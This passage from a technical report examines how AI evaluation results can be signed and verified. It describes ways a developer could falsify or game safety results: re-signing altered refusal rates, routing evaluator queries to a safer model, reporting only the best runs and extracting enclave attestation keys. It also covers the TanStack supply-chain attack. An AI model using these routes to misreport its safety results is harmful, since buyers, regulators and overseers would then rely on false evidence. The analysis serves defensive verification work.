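The result carrying the mark is not signed. EvalEval observes which account submitted the data, and readers have to trust that it recorded the account correctly. Anyone who takes over the account can submit false results that carry the mark. The coalition's guide mentions an organisation's "verified" account but does not explain who confirms that the account belongs to the organisation. A buyer who receives a copy of the record by email can't check it offline and has to go back to the site to see whether the mark is there and the numbers match.

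### The in-toto statement and its DSSE envelope

Several signing tools share a format that software developers created to record how programs are built. It has two layers. An in-toto statement contains a claim about a file, and an envelope called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) contains the statement and its signatures. Harbor Lab could use them like this:

```
STATEMENT
  _type           in-toto Statement, version 1
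  subject         name: model-m.weights    sha256: 7d3e...
  predicateType   evaluation result, version 1
  predicate       prompts: 1000, refused: 930, refusal_rate: 93

ENVELOPE
  payloadType     application/vnd.in-toto+json
  payload         the bytes of the statement, encoded as text
  signatures      keyid: harbor-lab-2026    sig: s
```

The subject identifies the file by its digest. The predicate is the claim about that file, and software uses the predicate type to determine how to read the claim. In a real statement, both `_type` and `predicateType` are web addresses used as names. Attested Delivery's *Interface Contracts*, a specification for software pipelines, tells verifiers to compare the predicate type as literal text and not to visit the address.

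Harbor Lab does not sign the payload alone. It signs these parts, with a space between each:

```
"DSSEv1"   length of type   type   length of payload   payload
```

Including the type prevents anyone from presenting the signed bytes as another kind of document. The lengths fix where the type ends and the payload begins, so nobody can move bytes from one to the other. The envelope preserves the statement's exact bytes, so no canonical form is needed.

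A valid envelope still leaves the verifier with several checks to make:

- **The key.** The `keyid` is only a hint about which key to try. The developer can write "harbor-lab-2026" there and sign with sk_F, so the buyer has to use the key it pinned for Harbor Lab.
- **The predicate type.** Gradle, which makes tools for building software, documents types for many claims, such as where a program's components came from or whether it met a set of policies. A genuine signature on one of these claims says nothing about a refusal rate.
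- **The subject.** Harbor Lab's statement about last year's Model M remains validly signed if somebody attaches it to this year's version. The buyer has to compute the digest of its own copy and compare the two. Attested Delivery therefore requires a digest as the identifier and forbids labels that can later refer to a different file, such as "latest".
- **The number of signatures.** An envelope can carry several. In itsavibe-ai's version of the format, a company that supplies AI tools can add its signature to the user's. Without it, the document drops to a lower level of trust but remains valid, so a buyer who needs both signatures has to require both.

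Comparing the subject is harder if Harbor Lab tests Model M through an online service, because the lab has no model file to hash. The lab can make the report the subject and put the model in the predicate, but the statement then identifies the model only by name.

GitHub requires its users to make some of these checks. Its manual page *gh attestation verify* requires them to validate the identity of the automated process that signed, and a longer version, *gh-attestation-verify*, also lists the file itself and the expected predicate type. By default, the command checks for a record of how the software was built, so a buyer checking an evaluation result would have to specify that result's predicate type.

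### insideLLMs and an identity check that is too broad

insideLLMs is a tool for running repeatable tests on language models. Each run produces a folder with the individual records, a summary, a report and a manifest. insideLLMs' *Verifiable Evaluation* describes three further commands. `attest` writes DSSE attestations about the run, `sign` signs them using Sigstore's tool Cosign, and `verify-signatures` checks the resulting signatures. Because signing is a separate step, a folder can contain DSSE files that nobody has signed.

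In insideLLMs, the signer is whoever runs the `sign` command, identified by a login or by the identity of an automated process. The trust anchor is Sigstore's root, plus an expected identity if the user supplies one. The basic verification command in the guide does not include an expected identity. Cosign has required one since version 2.0, so insideLLMs must either supply a value itself or use Cosign in some other way; which it does is not explained in the guide.

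A second example in the guide adds an identity constraint, but it specifies only the issuer, which is the service GitHub uses to identify its automated processes. Anyone with a GitHub account can run such a process. The developer of Model M could therefore do the following:

1. Copy Harbor Lab's run folder into a new GitHub project.
2. Change the refusal rate to 99.0% and generate new attestations.
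3. Sign them in an automated process belonging to that project.

The certificate would come from Sigstore and name the expected issuer, so the check in the example should pass. The check would reject a signature from someone who logged in through Google, but not one from another GitHub user.

Chainguard, which distributes software packaged for secure deployment, gives a better example in its instructions. Its Cosign command specifies the same issuer, plus the exact project, process and branch the signature must come from. If the buyer specified these details for Harbor Lab, the developer's signature would fail verification because it came from a different project.

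The guide describes `verify-signatures` as checking signature bundles and does not mention comparing the files in the folder with the digests in the attestations. Unless the command also makes that comparison, someone could change the report but not the signed attestation, without the command detecting it. A careful buyer would recompute the digests separately.

### Akka's evidence bundle

Akka, which makes software for building AI agents, offers a tool called Redkit for red-teaming, or testing a system by attacking it. Each run produces a signed in-toto statement in a DSSE envelope. According to Akka's documentation, the statement's contents include the versions of the dataset and evaluators, the software build and model under test, the attack styles and a digest of the final report.

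Those version numbers would help an auditor compare two runs, because a change of evaluator can alter a score even if the model stays the same. The documentation also says the envelope carries the outcome of every attempt, but its detailed list of fields doesn't include outcomes. If they are in the final report, the auditor also needs that file and has to compare its digest with the signed one.

The customer's build signs the bundle with its usual release key, so the evidence comes from the company whose product it describes. An auditor can attribute the bundle to the company but should not mistake it for an outside laboratory's report. One advantage of using the release key is that the company's own customers may already have pinned the right public key if they verify its releases.

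Akka tells auditors that any software that supports DSSE can verify the bundle. It doesn't explain where to get the public key or what to do without one, so the result depends on the auditor's software, which might stop or accept whichever key comes with the bundle.

### AIREP's assurance classes

AIREP, the protocol for recording individual decisions by AI systems, has clearer rules about trust. Its own format has four kinds of record. A Decision might record that a system blocked an answer, and a Control might record that it sent an instruction. An Execution might then record that another program carried out the instruction, and an Effect might record what somebody observed afterwards. The records are separate because sending an agent an instruction to stop does not prove that it stopped.

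The signature covers a digest of the record, and both computations include the record's type. For a Decision, Abak defines them as follows, where LF is a line break:

```
d = SHA-256("AIREP/0.2/hash/decision" || LF || canonical bytes)
s = Sign(sk, "AIREP/0.2/sig/decision" || LF || "ed25519" || LF
             || "sha256:" || d in hexadecimal)
```

Because the labels differ for each type, nobody can reuse the signature on a Decision for an Effect.

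A verifier then assigns the record to one of three classes. AIREP-Core means the record has the right structure and its digest matches its contents. AIREP-Authenticated also requires a valid signature under a key that the verifier accepts for that producer and has not revoked. AIREP-Witnessed also requires an independent witness's signature on the latest state of the chain of records. A dishonest witness could still sign two conflicting versions of the chain, and Abak leaves detecting this to outside logs or comparison between several witnesses.

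Under AIREP's rules, a public key declared inside a record is not enough to place that record in the Authenticated class. If it were, the developer of Model M could get a false record in Harbor Lab's name classed as Authenticated by signing it with sk_F and including pk_F, as in the re-signed report. That record stays at Core unless the verifier has separately accepted pk_F as Harbor Lab's key.

### The LightEval export

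AIREP also has an experimental exporter for LightEval, Hugging Face's tool for running benchmarks. The exporter reads a LightEval result file, computes digests of it and any accompanying logs, and writes a description of the evaluation and a list of the evidence. The user has to supply a separate file with facts that the exporter must not infer, including whether the evaluator was independent, what access it had and which safeguards were active.

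The exporter distinguishes missing results from good ones, so a test that the user declares as not run can't become a pass. If the results include a platform's verification token, the exporter can preserve the token's digest, but the token does not make the evaluation AIREP-Authenticated.

Exporting a benchmark result does not create any of AIREP's four signed records because, according to Abak, running a benchmark is not in itself a decision, an instruction or an executed action. An AIREP record can include the exported description, which the record's signature then covers, but only if there is a real event to record.

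For example, the buyer's release gate might read Harbor Lab's result and create a Decision to release Model M, with the exported description inside. The gate's operator would sign this record. A regulator could then attribute the decision to the buyer and see which evaluation the buyer had attached, but would need Harbor Lab's own signature to attribute the evaluation to Harbor Lab.

### The four questions compared

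In this table, "not documented" means that the system's documentation gives no answer. It does not mean that the system lacks the feature.

| System | What the signature covers | Who signs | Verifier's anchor | If the anchor is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation services of AWS, Google and OpenAI | No signature | Nobody | None | Nothing to check |
| ECP | No signature yet; one over the report is planned | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
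| Hugging Face's verified badge | Not documented | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's website; no key for outsiders documented | Outsiders cannot check the token |
| EvalEval's verified mark | No signature; the mark depends on the submitting account | Nobody | EvalEval's website | Readers of a copied record cannot check the mark |
| insideLLMs | Attestations about a test run | The user or an automated process | Sigstore's root and an optional identity | Not documented |
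| Akka's evidence bundle | A statement that includes the report's digest | The customer's build | Not documented | Not documented |
| AIREP record | The whole record, through its digest | The record's producer | A key in the verifier's configuration | The record stays at AIREP-Core |
| LightEval export on its own | No signature; it contains digests | Nobody | None | Nothing to check |

### Systems in use and experimental projects

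The platforms with the most results rely mainly on their websites for trust. EvalEval's collection contains around 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models, drawn from 31 reporting formats. Neither EvalEval nor Hugging Face reports how many results carry its verified mark, so the size of these platforms doesn't show how often readers see one. Hugging Face still labels its evaluation feature a work in progress and has to approve each new benchmark.

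Akka's signing tool is a commercial product, but customers have to request access and its behaviour may change without notice. The insideLLMs guide gives no information about who uses the tool. Wattamwar and colleagues report no large-scale deployment of ECP beyond their own testing.

AIREP is experimental too. Its beta version came out on 9 September 2026, and all 54 commands in its release test succeeded, but the project ran that test itself. One outsider has written a program that produces records for version 0.1.2, and Joel Hillier's independent verifier is for version 0.2. Nobody outside the project has yet shown a producer and a verifier working together on the same version. The project also wrote the LightEval export itself, so the export is not evidence that LightEval's users have adopted AIREP.

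The underlying formats are much better established in ordinary software than in AI. GitHub and Gradle support signed attestations, Chainguard distributes them with its software, and JFrog's *Deploy Evidence Directly Using Your Own DSSE* explains how customers of its software storage service can attach their own. The abstract of an October talk from OpenSSF (2026), an open-source software security group, describes AI models as still outside these systems, without signed attestations.

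Harbor Lab could use these established parts without waiting for a standard for AI evaluations. It could put the digest of its report in an in-toto statement, sign the statement with Cosign, and publish the exact identity that signs its reports. The buyer would configure its verifier with that identity and its issuer, agree with Harbor Lab on a predicate type, and reject any report that fails any check.

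## What does knowing the signer leave unproved about an evaluation?

Even if the buyer's software checks Harbor Lab's report with the right pinned key, pk_H, and the signature is valid, the reported refusal rate of 93.0% may be wrong or misleading. Harbor Lab may have made a mistake or lied, the developer may have misled the lab, or an intruder may have used the lab's private key.

### How a genuine report can still mislead

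A report's numbers may be false even if we know who signed it. Suppose Harbor Lab signs a report of a 93.0% refusal rate, but its software counts any response containing "I can't" as a refusal. If 60 of the 1,000 responses begin that way and then give the harmful instructions anyway, the true refusal rate is 87.0%. The signature is still valid because the lab did sign the report.

Harbor Lab may also have tested a different model from the one customers use. If it sends its requests to the developer's online service, the developer can route them to a version with an extra safety filter, and the lab will then report honestly on answers that did not come from the product.

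The report may also be out of date, for example if the developer retrains Model M in June, keeps the name and goes on showing buyers the March report.

A report with a known signer may still leave out bad runs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research on a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published only the top scorer. Picking the best of many runs can produce an impressive score by chance alone. Suppose Model M has a 93% chance of refusing any given request, and Harbor Lab runs a test of 100 fresh requests 27 times. The best run has about an even chance of reaching 98% or more. With 1,000 requests per run, the best of 27 would typically be only about 94.5%. A longer test does not help if the runs use different versions of the model, because one version may actually refuse more often than the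 others.

The signer may not be independent. The signature doesn't show whether the developer owns part of Harbor Lab or pays it only for results above 90%, and either should change how the buyer reads the report.

Finally, an intruder may have stolen Harbor Lab's key and signed the report with it. Only outside evidence, such as an independent timestamp from before the theft, can then distinguish the lab's reports from the intruder's.

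### What more signed content can narrow

Harbor Lab can make some of these problems easier to catch by signing more facts. A fuller report might look like this, with spaces added for reading:

```
{"type": "evaluation report", "signer": "Harbor Lab", "date": "12 March",
 "model": "Model M", "model_digest": "7d3e...", "filters": "none",
 "dataset": "harmful requests, version 4", "dataset_digest": "51c0...",
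 "runs_started": 1, "responses_digest": "e92a...",
 "prompts": 1000, "refused": 930, "refusal_rate": 93}
```

| Problem | Fields that help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| False numbers | The digests of the dataset and responses let an auditor who gets those files recount the refusals | Whether the model really gave those responses |
| A different model | A buyer with the model's files can compare their digest with the one in the report | Which model answers through an online service |
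| An old report for a new version | The model digest and date | The same gap for online services |
| Omitted runs | The number of runs commits the lab to a claim that a leak could disprove | Whether the number is true |
| A signer who is not independent | None | Who owns and pays the lab |
| An intruder with the key | None | Everything, because the intruder fills in every field |

The model digest is the most useful addition, provided that Harbor Lab computes it from the files it tested. If the developer supplies the digest instead, it is only the developer's claim with the lab's signature on it. The digest also covers only the files used to compute it, so a filter or standing instructions outside those files can change the refusal rate without changing the digest. The report has to describe those as well.

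To help buyers spot omitted runs, Harbor Lab can enter each run in a transparency log before it starts, which is better than giving a number. A buyer who finds three entries and one result can then ask about the other two. The lab could still run unlogged trials in private. A developer has less opportunity to run private trials if the evaluator keeps its test questions secret. In the tests that Trask and colleagues describe, code runs only after both sides approve it, so a developer could not secretly try 27 versions on the evaluator's questions.

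No field can settle independence, because the lab would be vouching for itself. The buyer has to look at ownership and contracts.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and its valid provenance statements

An intruder can get a valid signature without stealing a long-term key. In May 2026, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud spread malicious packages through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software. One victim was TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance statements, which are signed records of the project and automated process that built a package.

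On 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to TanStack's security advisory (OSV, *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys*, 2026). The code stole login details from computers that installed it and used them to infect more packages. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for building software, puts the total at more than 170 packages, including some under the names of the AI company Mistral and the software company UiPath.

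Tanner Linsley wrote TanStack's own account on the day of the attack. In the copy in traeai's *Postmortem*, he describes a chain of three weaknesses:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and one of the project's automated processes ran the attacker's code while checking it.
2. That code left altered files in a shared store, from which the release process later loaded them.
3. During the release, the altered files took a temporary login token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

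The project's tests failed, so the release process skipped its own publishing step, but the attacker's code published the packages anyway. An outside researcher raised the alarm about 20 minutes later. Linsley considers the failed tests lucky, since a more careful attacker could have stayed unnoticed for hours. He also notes that with this kind of publishing, nobody reviews individual releases. Once a project has set it up, any code in the release process can get a publishing token.

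The signatures correctly showed that the packages came from TanStack's repository, through its release process, on GitHub's build service, but they could not show that the process ran only the code TanStack intended. As SLSA points out, a user who checked for the expected builder would still have accepted the packages.

Several reports described the statements as meeting SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this, because that level requires a build service to prevent builds from influencing each other or accessing signing credentials. In its view, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and a service that met Level 3 would have stopped this attack.

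Two companies hit by the attack have published reassuring findings about their own products. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone altered its software, but the company still decided to replace the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs, and Mandiant found no evidence of tampering with the code that goes to users.

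Harbor Lab would face the same risk if an automated process signed its reports through Sigstore. A buyer could pin the exact project, process and branch, and still accept a false report from an intruder inside that process. The lab should therefore sign in a separate job that runs no test code and loads no shared files. This protects the signing identity, but the job would still sign a result that an intruder had already altered. An alert for any report signed during a failed run would catch an attack like the one on TanStack.

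### Hardware attestation and Attestable Audits

Hardware attestation provides evidence about the test that does not depend on Harbor Lab's word. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave, that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The hardware signs a statement containing digests of the software it loaded there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to link a test result to a particular model, test program and dataset:

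1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the dataset.
2. If the model is too large, the developer can load it into an enclave that makes a compressed version. The enclave publishes a signed statement linking the digests of the two versions.
3. A new enclave starts from public software and creates a key pair. The hardware signs a statement covering the software's digest and the new public key.
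4. The developer and the auditor check that statement, then encrypt the model and the test for that key. Neither sees the other's files.
5. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result in a transparency log, with a signed statement linking it to the digests of the model and the test.
6. When someone later uses the model, another enclave compares its digest with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. Otherwise it returns each answer with a statement linking it to the model and its test result.

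The last step addresses the swapped model and the outdated report, even for a customer who never sees the model's files. The design's text describes the statement in step 5 as covering the result, but the pseudocode includes only the two digests. An implementation has to include the result too, or someone could publish 99.0% next to a genuine statement about a run that gave 93.0%.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave could not use a graphics processor (GPU), so they ran a compressed model on ordinary processors. They compared it with the same compressed model outside an enclave and an uncompressed one on a GPU:

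| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

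The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this ratio matches the prices for ordinary processors without an enclave. By the same prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. This is still cheap in absolute terms for a small model. If Harbor Lab's 1,000 requests and responses came to 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), the test would cost about $12 and take 30 hours.

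The enclave itself made little difference to the scores, but the compressed model's accuracy on knowledge questions was 7.5 percentage points lower than the uncompressed model's. The statement from step 2 proves that one version came from the other, but not that they behave alike, so a buyer of the full model should want that version tested.

Newer hardware makes that easier. In a pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, AVERI (an institute that works on AI auditing) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with an NVIDIA GPU. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the responses. Trask and colleagues put the computing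 overhead below 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacle.

### The chip maker's key as trust anchor

To rely on an attested result, the buyer has to make three checks, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out for a similar system. The signature must lead back to the chip maker's key, the software's digest must match an approved one, and the statement must contain a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The trust anchor is now the chip maker's key together with the approved digest. The buyer also needs to get the digest of Harbor Lab's test from the lab itself. Otherwise the developer could run an easy test of its own in a genuine enclave and present a genuine attestation of 99.0%.

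In practice, the anchor may be less independent of the developer than the buyer would like. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype requires trust in Amazon. In the Gemini pilot, Google made the model, and its own services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI accepted that outsiders could not inspect all the code that ran the model. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can keep their secrets from each other during a test, but weaker evidence that the method protects against a developer substituting another model.

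Some attestation keys can be extracted. The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers with physical access to servers obtained keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases from fully updated machines with trusted status. They could then make an unprotected AI program appear to be running in an NVIDIA enclave. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which an older generation of AMD chips derives its attestation key.

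Someone with such a key could sign a statement that the approved test gave 99.0% when no test had taken place. If the buyer accepts any genuine chip from a manufacturer, the developer needs only one chip's key, and it can buy that chip itself. The buyer should therefore also ask who had access to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers behind WireTap, a related attack, similarly recommended requiring further permission before trusting a machine in networks that let anyone contribute a server. For Harbor Lab, this means running the test on hardware that the developer does not control. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware, which makes a false result harder to produce but gives an attacker more places to steal the model from.

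An attestation can also omit something important even when no key has been stolen. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in an AI service that runs in enclaves. The machine's operator could read protected memory by supplying start-up data that the attestation did not cover, and the attestation would still pass verification. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has fixed the flaw.

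### Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation results

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the test and computes a proof of a statement like this one:

```
Public:  the commitments to the model and the requests,
         the scoring rule, and the result (930 of 1,000)
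Secret:  the model's weights
Claim:   a model that matches its commitment, run on requests that
         match theirs, gives 930 responses that the rule counts
         as refusals
```

The buyer can check the proof without running the model or seeing its weights. If the claim is false, the developer has no practical way to make a proof that passes.

Computing the proof takes most of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights. One run took 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to check. *Sable* (2026) reports a faster method, which takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token on a model with about 32 billion weights. zkLLM took 40 to 64 times as long per weight and token on a 13-billion-weight model, partly because it ran on a slower GPU.

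At those rates, if each of Harbor Lab's 1,000 requests and its response came to 500 tokens, the proving time would be:

```
Sable:   32 billion × 500,000 × 0.48 to 0.75 ps  =  2.1 to 3.3 hours
zkLLM:   32 billion × 500,000 × 30.2 ps          =  5.6 days
```

This is a rough estimate, since the rate depends on the length of the texts. Still, it suggests that such proofs are more practical than they seemed in April 2026, when Bicakci called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. It also makes Ansari's estimate of five to ten years look too long for models of this size. *Sable* does not yet hide the weights, so it suits open models better than secret ones. *Sable* reports that another recent system, FlashProve, hides them at a similar cost per active weight, on texts of 1,024 tokens.

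These systems prove that a model produced certain outputs, but they don't prove its refusal rate, because someone still has to decide which responses are refusals. If another AI model decides, the proof has to cover that model too, which takes more computation. Otherwise Harbor Lab can count the refusals in the proven responses itself, but then the buyer again has to trust the lab's count.

Proving only a random sample of the computation takes less work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this layer by layer and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion weights. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each proof covers 8 of them at random. A developer who falsifies one layer in a response has a 90% chance of going undetected. To get from 930 refusals to 990, the developer has to falsify 60 responses, and the chance that all of them go undetected is 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. This holds only if the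 developer cannot predict which layers will be selected or retry until the selection is favourable.

The buyer still needs several things out of band, most importantly the commitment to the model. If the developer supplies both the commitment and the proof, it can prove a true result about a safer model that it does not sell, and the proof will pass. An embedded key creates the same problem. A buyer who has the weights can compute the commitment; otherwise, the buyer needs to get it from Harbor Lab or another party that has examined the product. The buyer also needs to get the commitment to the requests and the scoring rule from Harbor Lab.

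Some proof systems also require public parameters that are generated from a secret. Whoever generates them must then destroy the secret, because anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* uses parameters generated locally for testing. These are fine for measuring speed, but a buyer would need parameters that the developer did not generate.

### Audrey Tang's proposal for checkable safety cases

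Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, combines several of these techniques in a proposal for safety cases, the arguments that developers publish for why a model is safe to release. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, objects that outsiders cannot confirm that the inspected model is the one they use, or that the published record of the test is complete. The "Model 4.5" that people use today may differ from tomorrow's. Tang proposes three steps:

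1. Every version of a model in use has a digest as part of its name, and runs in a way that gives the same output when someone repeats the same input.
2. The safety tests run in an enclave, which records the full transcripts, the digests of the inputs and an attestation.
3. The developer places an identical copy of the system in escrow, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models exceed it on every risk that the developer tracks. Outsiders can then check the digest and repeat the tests.

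Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

The best argument for this approach is that a developer must commit itself before knowing which questions people will ask. If it tested a safer version than the one it released, the two would have different digests, and anyone who compared them could find out. Even a check years later can discourage cheating if the developer expects to still be in business. Keeping the questions secret during the test also keeps them useful, because a developer that has seen them may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident.

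A complete transcript shows everything that happened in one run, but not whether there were other runs. A customer of an online service cannot compute the model's digest, so before the release it has to trust the name or get a proof with each answer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign outputs so that people can attribute them to specific weights. Tang's example of a release condition may take years to come true, or lead to disputes about whether it has, and by then the buyer will long since have decided whether to use the model.

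A more basic objection is that evaluations are often weak because of the test itself, which cryptography does not improve. Suppose all of Harbor Lab's 1,000 requests are in English, and Model M refuses only 60% of the same requests in Swahili. An enclave, a proof and a later public replay would all confirm 93.0%, and a buyer with Swahili-speaking users would still be misled. Abak stresses in discussing AIREP that evidence is not truth. Bicakci likewise says that attestation covers only the process, and leaves the quality of the decision to separate audits and human review.

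Secrecy makes this harder, because outsiders cannot judge questions they cannot see. Tang's scheme would be stronger if the evaluator also published its questions after retiring them, along with the digest it had signed beforehand. Readers could then see that the Swahili requests were missing, and use the digest to confirm that the published questions were the ones the lab had used.
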